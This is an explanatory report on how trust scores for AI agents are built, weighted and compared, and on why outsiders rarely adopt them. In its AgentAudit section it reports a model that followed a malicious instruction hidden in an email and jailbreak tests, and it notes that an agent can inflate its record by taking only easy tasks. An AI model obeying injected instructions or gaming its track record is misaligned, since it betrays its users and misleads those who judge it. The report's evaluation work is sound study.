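# Why trust scores for AI agents multiply and are rarely adopted by anyone but their makers

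## What an agent trust score is and what counts as adoption

An agent trust score is a number or grade that indicates how far people can rely on an AI agent. An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to take actions over many steps, such as running code, using tools or making payments. The score usually combines several measurements into one figure. Companies, researchers and designers of internet protocols have all published such scores, and many explain theirs by comparing them to the consumer credit score, the three-digit number that American lenders use to judge whether a borrower will repay.

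*The Credit Score for AI* (Arora, 2026) introduces AURA, which the security company Safe Security uses to rate agents from 0 to 100. VIZI advertises "credit scoring for the autonomous economy" and rates agents from 300 to 850 based on their cryptocurrency wallet activity. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), a draft internet protocol, also builds on the credit score analogy but uses a scale from 0.0 to 1.0. Qova, which Chainlink lists as a credit bureau for AI agents, scores them from 0 to 1000, with letter grades from AAA to D. In April 2026, the credit bureau Experian announced a registry with "dynamic trust scoring" for agents (Experian, 2026).

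If one agent scored 80 on AURA, 640 with VIZI and 0.7 from an issuer following Hood's draft, nobody could say whether the three results agreed. AURA's score includes speed and business value. VIZI's uses factors such as how much money the agent keeps in reserve and whom it trades with. Hood leaves the formula to each issuer, as its "intellectual property and competitive differentiator". HOL's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score*, a draft method from the group Hashgraph Online, notes that a 4.8-star rating, a 92% success rate and a top-ten ranking are on different scales, and proposes another score to combine them.

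So why do people keep making new scores when they could share one, and does anyone besides the makers use them?

### Agents, and the strangers who deal with them

In Arora's example of an agent at work, a user mentions a customer meeting in New York next Tuesday. The agent checks the calendar, books a flight on the preferred airline, reserves a hotel near the meeting and sends the itinerary to the expense system. Agents differ from ordinary chatbots by degree. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes them by the complexity of the goal and the environment, and by how adaptable and autonomous the system is. By that standard, ChatGPT alone is not an agent, but a system that can, from a single request, search for papers, filter them and summarise the findings is. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed products, requires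 a system to do most tasks independently, though it may still consult its user on critical decisions.

The company that runs an agent can watch it, read its logs and switch it off, but a stranger who deals with the agent can't. *The Agent Trust Score* (Baba, 2026) describes a buyer in an online marketplace who needs a market researcher and finds five anonymous agents offering to do the job. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, a standards body, raises a related worry for merchants in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), asking who is on the other end when an agent starts a transaction and how anyone would confirm it.

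Sometimes the stranger is itself an agent. The *Trust Index Open Specification* (2026), from the domain registrar GoDaddy, opens with a payment agent that has verified the identity of an invoicing agent and must still decide whether to trust it with $50,000. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) explains that monitoring delegated work and verifying the result both cost money, and that greater trust reduces the need for each. An agent that hires others thousands of times a day cannot read a dossier on every one, so VIZI promises an answer in under 100 milliseconds.

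Insurers want a signal of how trustworthy an agent is because they have to price the damage it could cause. Rune Kvist of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures agents, told Fortune (2025) that liability grows because agents are sold as doing the customer's work. Kvist also recalled that customers were wary of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

### How a trust score differs from its neighbours

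A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its result describes how a system did on those tasks, whereas a trust score predicts how an agent will behave for people whose tasks may be quite different. Even the benchmark result may need checking before anyone relies on it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) adds a stage after the benchmark that checks whether the grader reproduces the recorded score, whether the agent did the work to earn it, whether the agent's claim of success matches the outcome, and whether a repeat run falls in the same band.

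A certificate records that somebody checked an agent, or the firm behind it, against a list of requirements. AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1, has more than fifty controls in six areas and uses third-party audits, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. It does not rank its holders. Engineers also use "certificate" more narrowly, for the cryptographic credential that shows a website controls its domain name. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of a public blockchain registry for agents, points out that such credentials authenticate domains but not conduct.

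A trust score is closer to reputation than to trust, as Tomašev and colleagues define the terms. In their usage, an agent's reputation is its track record, which anyone can look up and check, while trust is a threshold that each delegator sets privately for a given task. An agent with a good reputation can therefore still fail to qualify for a high-stakes task. The most familiar kind of reputation comes from user feedback, but some makers distance their scores from it. Baba, for example, says its score is "not a user review" but a calculation from behaviour. Behavioural records also have weaknesses. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can build a spotless history by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

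These are not the only grounds for trusting an agent. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites a taxonomy by Hu and Rong with six of them (brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint). A trust score can draw on several at once, and HOL's method takes in benchmark results, user feedback and uptime checks together. The distinctive step is the compression. In the usual form, a maker scores an agent on *n* components, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, gives each a weight *w*, with the weights adding up to 1, and publishes the sum:

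*T* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

*AgentAudit* (2026), for instance, combines ten components this way. The sum is convenient but loses information. In a worked example from the *Trust Index Open Specification*, a travel agent and a trading bot receive similar composites of 69 and 62. But the travel agent scores 88 out of 100 on safety and 15 on solvency (its ability to pay for damage), while the trading bot scores 45 on safety and 85 on solvency. Someone about to wire money and someone about to hand over medical records should choose differently between them, but they can't tell which to choose from the composite.

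### Reliability, validity and commensurability

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. A kitchen scale is reliable if its readings match when you weigh the same bag of flour three times. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adds the condition that the thing measured must not have changed between measurements. That is easy to ensure with flour but not with an AI agent, because the developer may replace the underlying model, and then a different score may be correct.

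When human or AI judges do the scoring, reliability also means that the judges agree. A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between judges and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a minimum of 0.80 for scores used to decide whether to deploy an agent, and 0.67 for exploratory work.

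Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it claims to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats systematic error as a problem of validity and random error as a problem of reliability. A scale that always adds fifty grams is therefore reliable but not valid. A driving test is valid to the extent that those who pass go on to drive safely. It can fail by leaving out part of the skill, such as motorway or night driving, or by rewarding something else, such as memorising the examiner's route. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) takes these two threats to validity from the psychologist Samuel Messick, and adds that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test. For example, passing a driving test may be good evidence that someone can drive a car safely but poor evidence that they can handle a lorry.

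The argument from an agent's score to a decision has several steps, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* sets out following the measurement theorist Michael Kane. Somebody must infer a score from what the agent did, use that score to estimate performance on similar tasks, use that estimate to predict performance in the real setting, and finally make a decision. Caban proposes estimating how much validity an agent test keeps by multiplying the shares that survive the choice of tasks, the simulation of users and the judging. If the three stages keep 70%, 80% and 75%, the whole test keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%. Caban offers this as a heuristic, not a theorem, and the exact product deserves little confidence. Whatever the exact figure, judges who all see the same distorted evidence can agree perfectly and still be wrong.

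Two numbers are commensurable when they measure the same quantity on the same scale, or on scales with a known conversion. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings are commensurable because °F = 1.8 × °C + 32. No formula converts a restaurant's hygiene grade into its score for cooking. Giving two scores the same range does not make them commensurable, and may mislead. Rossi (2022), in *Understanding the Risks of Multiple Credit Scores in Mortgage Lending*, a paper hosted by the credit-score company FICO, makes this complaint about a competitor that moved to FICO's range of 300 to 850. FICO is an interested party, but the argument also applies to agent scores. A 77 on AURA is a fairly good mark, while *KYA* (2026), which also uses a scale of 0 to 100, gives a 77 to an agent it classes as high risk.

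HOL's remedy is to convert every input to a scale from 0 to 100 before averaging. In its sample record, an uptime of 0.997 becomes 99.7 and a credibility figure of 1462 becomes 73.1. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but it gives no reason to treat a point of uptime as worth a point of credibility, and averaging the two requires one.

### A ladder of adoption

Ways of using a metric differ greatly in what they require of the user and what they prove, so it helps to separate five levels of use.

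| Rung | What an outsider does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned by others | Cites, lists or discusses the metric | Citations, press coverage, entries in surveys |
| Run by others | Applies the metric to agents of its own choosing | Results published by someone other than the maker |
| Replicated by others | Repeats a measurement that the maker has published and compares the results | Two independent sets of results for the same agents |
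| Relied on in a decision | Lets the metric change a purchase, a loan, a premium or a permission | A stated threshold, or a record of choices that follow the score |
| Required by a rule or contract | Makes the metric a condition that binds other parties | The text of a law, tender, policy or contract |

Independent adoption means that a party uses a metric for its own decisions or research, and neither made the metric nor was paid to use it. A paper that cites a trust score as related work but never computes it has not adopted it. At the highest level of adoption, where a metric is required, the adopter is whoever writes the requirement, because the firms that comply did not choose the metric. A metric can also skip levels. An insurer can put a score into a contract before anyone has replicated it, so the score can have consequences before there is much reason for confidence in it.

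It is harder to say whether use by a maker's own customers counts as adoption. Some of them surely make decisions with the score. But a company that buys a monitoring product gets the maker's score with it, so the purchase does not show whether the company would have chosen that score over the alternatives. The maker also chooses which customers to publicize. And a business may keep using a score because leaving is difficult. theCUBE Research warns of agents whose ability to transact depends on someone else's registry, "priced per query, with no exit path". An outsider gives better evidence of a score's worth if it spends its own time on that score when it could have used a rival or none.

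A maker's claims of independence or collaboration don't show that anyone else has adopted its score. The press release for Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026), a security rating of more than 100 agents, calls it the first independent rating of its kind. Independence from the firms whose agents it rates would be valuable, but a rating can be independent without being adopted by anyone other than its maker. Experian names Visa, Cloudflare and Skyfire as collaborators in its agent service, but a company that helps build a system is not an outsider who chose it.

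### Three candidate conditions for success

Some metrics become trusted infrastructure, meaning that many parties routinely rely on them without re-examining them each time. Three hypothesized conditions might explain which metrics do.

One hypothesis is that independent replication leads to adoption. If outsiders re-run a measurement and get the same result, later users can rely on it without trusting the maker's word. If this is right, outsiders should replicate a metric before others rely on it, and widely used metrics that nobody ever replicated would count against the hypothesis.

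Another is open data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish the result on every test item, because a total score alone gives others little to check whether the test supports its makers' interpretation. A trust score would also need outcome data, meaning records of what the agents later did, because nobody can test its predictions without them. Open data might help adoption directly by making a score easier to try, or it might help only by making replication possible.

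The remaining candidate is an institutional sponsor, meaning a regulator, large buyer, insurer, standards body or similar organisation that requires, funds or maintains the metric. A sponsor can bring many users at once, which could start a network effect, where each new user makes the metric more useful to the rest. A sponsor could also get a poor metric widely adopted, so evidence that sponsors increase adoption would not show that the metrics they back are valid.

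The available evidence addresses some parts of these hypotheses better than others. The scores' specifications show whether a maker publishes its formula and data, but contain almost nothing about use. Counts and surveys can show how often outsiders reuse a measure, and whether reused measures tend to have open data or a sponsor. They cannot easily show which came first, because a popular metric attracts replicators and sponsors, who can also make a metric popular. They also miss private use, such as an underwriter consulting a score without citing it. Theory suggests why people might prefer building a new measure to adopting an existing one, but not how much each reason matters in practice.

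Side-by-side tests of rival scores can show how reliable the scores are and whether they can be compared, but an excellent score may still have no users. In a public registry, researchers can see what participants do as well as what makers promise, provided they can detect Sybil reviewers (accounts that one party controls but presents as separate people). However, a registry covers only one system. Case histories from software, lending and security cover the years or decades that adoption takes, and can show the order in which replication, data release and sponsorship happened. But they are prone to selection bias, because historians write about the metrics that survived, and a forgotten metric may also have had open data, willing replicators and a sponsor.

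## How current trust scores are built and who uses them

*AgentAudit*, which appeared in September 2026, explains in full how to turn an agent's behaviour into one number. It came out of an internship programme at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, and anyone can download the code.

### From a recorded run to a single number

The process starts with a task in a simulated environment, such as a bank, a mailbox or a travel service. The environment holds the correct answers, hidden from the agent (for example, that the cheapest flight from Delhi to Mumbai costs ₹5,000). While the agent works, a logger records the prompt the model received, the plan it made, every tool call and result, and the final answer. Scoring begins after the run and uses only this record. The method therefore works for agents of almost any design, but some modules cannot run on proprietary products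 that expose little of their inner workings.

Ten modules then each give a score from 0 to 100:

- Instruction integrity: did the user's request reach the model unaltered?
- Planner: was the plan logical and efficient?
- Memory: did the agent retrieve the right stored information?
- Tool selection: did it choose suitable tools?
- Tool invocation: did it give them the right inputs?
- Tool correctness: did the tools' output match the hidden answer?
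- Alignment: does the model's reasoning about a harmful request hold up when the tester asks for a justification?
- Tool faithfulness: does the final answer match what the tools returned?
- Security: did the agent resist six kinds of attack?
- Execution integrity: did it follow the expected sequence of steps, even if the answer was right?

Some of these checks are mechanical, but others, including those on planning, alignment and faithfulness, depend partly on another language model acting as a judge.

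The total is a weighted sum. Instruction integrity and tool correctness count for 0.15 each. Planner, tool selection, tool invocation and alignment count for 0.10 each, memory, tool faithfulness and security for 0.08 each, and execution integrity for 0.06. *AgentAudit* justifies the top two weights by arguing that a failure at either stage invalidates every later stage. That supports ranking those two first, but it doesn't explain why each should get 0.15 rather than 0.25. *AgentAudit* acknowledges that the weights are not yet empirically calibrated.

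Security makes up 8% of the total score and is itself a weighted sum, in which resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) counts for a fifth. Jailbreak resistance is therefore 0.20 × 0.08 = 1.6% of the total, so an agent that scored 0 on it and 100 on everything else would get 98.4. In practice, a successful jailbreak would probably lower the scores of other modules too, but the example shows how little one serious weakness can affect an average of many scores.

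To deal with this problem, the developers cap the total at 30 if security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or less. Suppose an agent scores 95 on nine modules and 20 on security. Its weighted sum is 0.92 × 95 + 0.08 × 20 = 89, and the cap cuts this to 30. With 30 on security, the same agent would keep a total of 89.8. The cap catches some severe failures that an average would hide, but a tenth of a point on one module can move the total by almost 60 points. It doesn't catch the jailbreak failure above, because that agent's security score is still 80. Execution integrity can also trigger the cap, even though the developers gave it the lowest weight because they regard drift from the expected steps as only a "quality signal".

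The developers tested the method on five models, running each once on nine tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 95.1, GPT-5 80.6, Sarvam 105B 57.6, Llama 3.3 70B 45.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 22.6. The gap between the top two comes almost entirely from two runs, one with hidden instructions in an email and one with a jailbreak, in which GPT-5's score was capped at 30. On the other seven tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 95.6 and GPT-5 95.0. One trial per task is too few to tell whether GPT-5 is weak against those attacks or had two bad runs. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged every run, including its own, which the developers disclose as a limitation.

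*AgentAudit*'s total scores also conflict with the labels it gives each run. On the email task, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 but got the label "unsafe compliance", which means that it understood a malicious instruction and carried it out. GPT-5 scored 30 and got "safe by incompetence", which means that it avoided the attack only because it failed to understand the task. On a trip-planning task with no attack, both models got "unsafe compliance" and scored 90 or more. Someone choosing an agent to handle email would need to know whether to believe the label or the score.

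### Weights can decide the winner

Even if every component score were accurate, the ranking would still depend on the weights. Take two agents and three components:

| | Security | Task success | Consistency | Total with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Total with weights 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 71.25 |
| Agent B | 65 | 95 | 85 | 77.5 | 85 |

Agent A scores higher if security gets half the weight, and agent B scores higher if task success does. With the weight on consistency fixed at 0.25, the ranking reverses when the weight on security is about 0.46. The agents behave the same way in both cases. A bank might reasonably prefer the first set of weights and a marketing team the second.

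Some products let customers decide how agents are scored. *Edit the AI trust score settings*, a help page from the data-management company Collibra, explains how customers can change the weights and the ranges that count as red, orange or green. This is sensible within one company, which knows what it needs from its agents. But two companies could then give the same agent different colours, and neither colour would mean much to an outsider.

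Outcome data would make the choice of weights less arbitrary. If agents with low security scores later caused more losses than agents with low consistency scores, that would be a reason to give security more weight.

### What the other makers disclose

Three other scores can be compared with AURA, AGTP-TRUST and HCS-25. *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a score that limits how much an agent can spend. *Introducing the FAITH Framework for AI Systems*, by lasallebrowne, offers an AI equivalent of the FICO credit score. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes the method behind the company's security rating.

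| Score and maker | Inputs | Weights | Reason for the weights | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentAudit*, from an Indian ministry's internship programme | Ten modules that score a recorded run | 0.06 to 0.15 | Some failures spoil later stages | Code, formula and totals for each task |
| AGTP-TRUST, by Hood of Nomotic | Five dimensions, including identity and past behaviour | None set | Left to each issuer | The format and the issuer's signature |
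| Payment trust score, by Sharif of CyberSecAI | Code checks, success rate, consistency, tenure and anomalies | 0.20 each, adjustable | None | The formula, but not an agent's component scores |
| HCS-25, by HOL | Up to 17 inputs, such as uptime, feedback and benchmarks | 0.5 to 6, adjustable | Offered for the largest weight | Formula, inputs and weights |
| AURA, by Safe Security, as Arora describes it | Seven factors, from accuracy to business impact | Undisclosed | None | The names of the factors |
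| FAITH, by lasallebrowne | Organisation, industry, ten attributes, risk and track record | Built into the formula | Attributes should count for half | The formula and invented examples |
| AIRQ, by Adversa AI | 21 security factors, scored from public evidence | 7% to 20% for 16 factors; the other five count equally | "Editorial judgment" | Formula and agent profiles |

None of these makers reports a test of whether agents with low scores later failed more often.

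Hood's and Sharif's documents appear on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. This may make them seem more authoritative than they are. Anyone can post an individual internet draft there without the IETF's endorsement. Drafts last at most six months unless their authors renew them, and they carry a standard notice that they should be cited only as "work in progress". Hood posted a fourth version in October 2026. Sharif's payment draft was due to expire on 26 September 2026.

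Hood specifies how issuers should send, date and sign a score. In Hood's sample record, an agent has 0.95 for provenance, 0.80 for attestation, 0.70 for behavioural history, 0.85 for compliance and a blank for peer reputation. The four numbers average 0.825, but the overall score is 0.78, and the recipient cannot find out why. The signature guards against forgery by proving who issued the score, but it doesn't prove that the score is accurate. Hood recommends that issuers publish their methods, and warns that a score based on compliance with the issuer's own policies mostly shows whether the issuer trusts the agent.

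AURA is even harder to examine. Arora denies that the score is a black box, but says it comes from "some complicated math under the hood" and gives neither the formula nor any results.

A published formula at least lets outsiders find problems. Sharif averages five components, then adds half a point for each successful payment, up to 30 points. Sixty successful payments could therefore lift an agent from 50 to 80 and raise its limit for a single payment from $100 to $50,000. Sharif imposes waiting periods totalling 44 days for this climb, but acknowledges that a patient fraudster could still reach the top level. Some of the numbers also conflict. Sharif writes that 90 days of inactivity "effectively drops" an agent to the lowest level, where it can't spend anything. But the penalty is only 30 points, so an agent with a score of 90 would fall to 60 and could still make payments of $1,000.

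The problems with FAITH are more basic. In one of lasallebrowne's examples, a medical start-up gets 17.6 points for its organisation, industry and attributes, and 3 × (3 + 5) = 24 points for its margin of safety, for a total of 41.6. The 5 is a bonus for a "bronze" track record. A "gold" record would raise the total to 71.6, and a "red" one would lower it to −3.4. lasallebrowne doubles the average attribute score to give attributes "50% weight", but here they supply only 7.6 of the 41.6 points, or 18%. The first 3 in the safety calculation appears to be the risk level, which lasallebrowne defines by potential harm. If so, a system that could do more harm gets a higher score. Raising the risk level to 5, for example, would raise the total to 57.6.

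Adversa AI provides much more detail. AIRQ combines three quantities: attack surface *A* (how easily someone can compromise the agent), blast radius *B* (how much damage a compromised agent can do) and defence controls *D*. The formula is:

AIRQ = *B* × (*A* × *D*/7 + 5) / (*A* + 5)

When *D* is 7, which Adversa AI treats as adequate defence, the fraction equals 1 and the score is *B*. So if two agents have the same attack surface and defence, the one that can do more damage gets the better score. An agent with *A* = 9, *B* = 9 and *D* = 7 scores 9, which Adversa AI calls "minimal risk". An agent with *A* = 2, *B* = 2 and the maximum defence of 15 scores 2.65, which it calls "critical risk".

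Adversa AI deliberately marks down agents that can do little, because it describes the score as a measure of how much capability an organisation can safely adopt. But a buyer who took the band names literally would conclude that the limited, well-defended agent was the dangerous one. Scoring the 21 factors more carefully would not fix this validity problem.

The evidence behind AIRQ is also uneven. An attack surface score gets worse when researchers publish an attack on the agent, so a popular agent that many people have studied may look worse than an obscure one with the same flaws. A pipeline of AI systems gathers the public evidence and assigns the scores, and people review what it flags. Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* says the rating involves no hands-on testing, and the company acknowledges that two raters could score the same agent differently.

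HCS-25 is the easiest of the seven to recompute. HOL's sample record, with its 99.7 for uptime and 73.1 for credibility, has a total of 87.4. Those two inputs have a weight of 1 each, and an arithmetic test contributes 86 with a weight of 0.5. The remaining input, a check on the agent's outputs, has two parts, which HOL's *HCS-25 (Adapter): Output Verification (Informative)* combines as 0.7 × 92.3 + 0.3 × 85 = 90.1, with a weight of 1. The calculation is then:

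(99.7 + 73.1 + 90.1 + 0.5 × 86) / 3.5 = 87.4

The published total is therefore reproducible, as HOL promises, but independent replication would mean measuring the uptime and re-running the tests.

HOL also promises scores that people can compare across registries, but its design makes them hard to compare. According to HOL's *HCS-25 (Appendix): Adapter Catalog Index (Informative)*, an agent in ERC-8004, a public blockchain registry, would typically get a score from uptime, user feedback and credibility. A tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to software, would get one from uptime, connectivity, popularity among programmers, and simple mathematics and science questions. Both could score 80 for unrelated reasons. HOL's *HCS-25 (Appendix): Adapter Catalog (Informative)* also lets each implementer choose its own inputs, weights and rules.

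HCS-25 gives its largest weight, 6, to Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. HOL's reason is that these votes are independent human judgments and among the strongest evidence of capability in its catalogue. The weight applies mainly to listings of models. If all five inputs that HOL suggests for such listings are present, Chatbot Arena accounts for 6/10.3, or 58%, of the total. The resulting score may be a fair summary of which model people prefer to talk to, but it is a poor basis for deciding which one to trust with a bank account.

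### No standard, so another score

Many of these documents point out that no standard exists, then propose a new measure. Sharif writes that platforms have "no standardised mechanism" for assessing an agent's trustworthiness, and proposes one. lasallebrowne argues that AI needs standardised trust metrics and that FAITH "fills this gap". Adversa AI launched AIRQ in June 2026 as the comparison framework that the industry "has lacked". HOL responds to incompatible platform scores with a method that implementers can adapt.

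The gap a new trust score appears to fill can depend on what its maker compares it with. *AgentAudit* compares six evaluation frameworks in a table, and only AgentAudit has a tick in every column. The columns are features that its developers chose to build, and the other five frameworks are benchmarks for capability, security or truthfulness. The table includes no other composite trust score, although AURA, Sharif's payment score and AIRQ had all come out earlier in the year.

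Some of the gaps are real. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) also starts from the lack of a standard measure, but it studies a different question, how much agents trust each other. In Chen's experiment, agents play a survival game in which checking a teammate's work costs a coin and relying on a wrong answer can be fatal. Chen measures trust by how much less a model checks than the same model does with no memory of earlier games. With a reliable teammate, four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. None of the seven scores could have produced that result. *TrustChain Trust* (2026), another internet draft, also fills a real gap by adding a trust calculation to an existing protocol whose specification had left it out.

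But most of the seven scores address much the same question of how far someone can rely on a given agent. In *Agent Identity Framework*, Sharif (2026) has since made a good case against answering it separately each time. If every developer makes independent choices about identity and trust, Sharif argues, services built on one system can't verify agents built on another. Sharif adds that voluntary security measures tend to spread unevenly, and that encrypted web connections became near-universal only when browsers, cloud providers and certificate authorities pushed them. If the same holds for trust scores, a better formula will not be enough to get one adopted.

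Even Sharif's two drafts use the levels L0 to L4 differently. In the payment draft, an agent's score determines its level, which sets its spending limit. In the later draft, the level indicates how thoroughly an authority has verified the agent's identity, so an agent at L3 in one draft may not be at L3 in the other.

Organisations that support one score may also back another. Hedera, which runs the network that HOL builds on, names GoDaddy as a founding member of HOL's partner programme, but GoDaddy has its own Trust Index. Adversa AI lists the Cloud Security Alliance among the organisations whose people contributed to AIRQ, and the Cloud Security Alliance has described plans to extend RiskRubric, a separate rating scheme, from AI models to agents. Hood invites credit bureaus such as Experian to issue scores in the AGTP format, but Experian has announced its own.

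### Where the scores stand on the ladder of adoption

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that any of the seven has got past the first rung, where outsiders mention a score without using it. But the searching was limited. One web search for outside users of HCS-25 found none, and one for AIRQ found coverage of its launch but no users. The evidence for the other five comes only from their makers' own documents, without a separate search for users.

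AIRQ is on the first rung because of its press coverage. People at the Coalition for Secure AI and the Cloud Security Alliance have also commented favourably on it, but Adversa AI lists both organisations as contributors, so their comments are weak evidence of outside interest.

HOL lists an outside company, ThoughtProof, as a provider of output checks that can feed into the HCS-25 score, but supplying an input does not mean relying on the result. HOL's production example for the Chatbot Arena input, in *HCS-25 (Adapter): Chatbot Arena (Informative)*, comes from its own registry. In February 2026 HOL moved its specifications to a project of the Linux Foundation, a large host of open-source software. HOL's *Hashgraph Online Contributes Community-Developed Consensus Specifications to Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust* (2026) described trust scoring as "forthcoming", and *HCS-25* still marks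 the standard as in progress. The foundation gives the specifications a neutral home, which might help later, but it does not require anyone to use the score.

It is less clear whether AGTP-TRUST has outside users. Hood's list of changes mentions implementations that have already shipped but doesn't name them. If other companies built these, they would count as outside use of part of the specification. But the features involved concern how a server loads and displays an agent's identity tier, and could work without anyone calculating a trust score.

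The remaining four have no documented outside use. A government ministry hosted the *AgentAudit* project, but nothing indicates that it requires the score for anything. Sharif's payment draft names Sharif's own service, AgentPass, as the authority that issues scores, and points to a software package from the same source. Arora describes AURA as a replacement for manual checks at Safe Security, its maker. lasallebrowne describes insurance payouts and company sales based on FAITH scores, but states that all the firms, data and scenarios are hypothetical.

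Finding no outside user doesn't prove that there is none. A Safe Security customer may be using AURA to decide which agents to deploy, and would have little reason to announce it. Someone may have run the AgentAudit code without publishing the results. An outsider could repeat AgentAudit's 45 runs to check whether the ranking holds, but AURA's customers have no published formula or results to check.

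## Counts and surveys of which measures get reused

Seven trust scores have no documented outside user. Whether that makes them failures depends on how often new measures are used by anyone but their makers. Researchers have counted reuse for two related kinds of measure, AI benchmarks and psychological tests. In both, a few measures are used heavily and most are used very little.

### Benchmarks in company announcements

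For AI, *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records every benchmark found in the press releases and blog posts in which 11 companies and research groups announced 139 models in 2025. The builders include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

The announcements featured 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one builder's announcements, including 89 (38.5% of the total) that appeared in just one release. The other 57 of those 146, about a quarter of the total, appeared in two or more releases from the same builder, so repeated use does not necessarily mean that a benchmark has spread to other builders.

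About 17 benchmarks were each highlighted by six or more builders. The most highlighted, AIME 2025, which consists of questions from an American school mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the releases that Baack and colleagues analysed. The tenth appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

Only 36 of the 231 benchmarks came wholly or partly from a builder that tested its own models on them, so builders were not mostly promoting their own work. The other 195 were used only by builders that had no part in making them, which puts them at least on the second rung of the ladder, where others run the measure. None of the seven trust scores is known to have got that far. But this comparison overstates how well benchmarks do, because the dataset includes only those that at least one builder used. On the other hand, the one-year window makes reuse look rarer than it is, because 28.1%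 of the benchmarks came out in 2025 itself, and a second builder had little time to use any that appeared in the autumn.

Announcements are also advertising. A builder can run many benchmarks in private and publish the results that look best, so the dataset shows what builders want customers to see. They may rely on different results to decide whether a model is ready.

The people who write benchmarks increasingly work in industry. Across the whole dataset, 43.9% of benchmark authors had an industry affiliation and 39.0% an academic one. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% industry and 33.0% academic, and among those that Western builders highlighted, industry's share reached 64.5%. Home-grown benchmarks are also unusually new, with 52.8% of the 36 published in 2025. Baack and colleagues may be right that this is a growing trend, but the announcements cover only one year,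 so it is hard to rule out that builders have always promoted their latest benchmarks and dropped them soon afterwards.

Even when builders use the same benchmark, they disagree about what it measures. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that featured it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai called it a test of reasoning in some releases. xAI first listed it under coding and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader comparing two companies on "reasoning" could be looking at a coding test for one and a science exam for the other. A trust score would face the same problem if several companies adopted it.

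### Do valid benchmarks get more use?

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions released in January 2025, offers a partial test of whether a benchmark loses users when someone finds serious errors in it, as it should if validity drives adoption. In July, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that 29% (±3.7 points) of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted directly with peer-reviewed research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the year's mentions of the exam came after this review, and concluded that criticism seems to have little effect on a benchmark's popularity.

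The share of mentions that came after the review, just over 60%, could mean that the review had no effect or that it slowed the exam's spread. About half of the exam's first year came after the review, so a constant rate of mentions would have put about 50% of them there. If the rate had instead risen steadily from zero, as it might for a new test, the share would have been about 75%.

The builders may also have had a decent reason to keep using the exam. Chemistry makes up 7% of it, and biology and medicine 11%. If the error rate held for all of those questions, bad answers would affect about 0.29 × 18% = 5% of the whole. That would be acceptable for a rough ranking of models, but not for measuring how well a model does chemistry. The case shows that a benchmark can keep its place in announcements after a public finding of serious errors. The same is true of MMLU, an older test of general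 knowledge, which was still the tenth most popular benchmark in 2025 although researchers had found many wrong answers in it. Validity is evidently not required for this kind of use, but to find out whether it helps, someone would have to compare the later use of well-validated and poorly validated benchmarks of similar age and subject.

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They narrowed these down to 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered a fixed list of questions about each of the 445.

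The reviewers found that 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Even an argument that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier tests could count as evidence, with no data on how models later performed in use. More demanding checks were rarer: 35.2% compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject, 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because when two reviewers independently read each of 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

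Bean and colleagues didn't record how often anyone used the benchmarks afterwards, but combining the two datasets gives a crude estimate. Of the 231 benchmarks in the company announcements, 28.1% came out in 2025, too late for the conference review, so at most 166 could also be among the review's 445. At least 279 conference benchmarks, or 63%, therefore didn't appear in any of the 11 builders' 2025 announcements. The true number is probably much higher, because far fewer than 166 benchmarks are likely to be in both datasets. Academic researchers may still use many of the benchmarks that the builders didn't mention.

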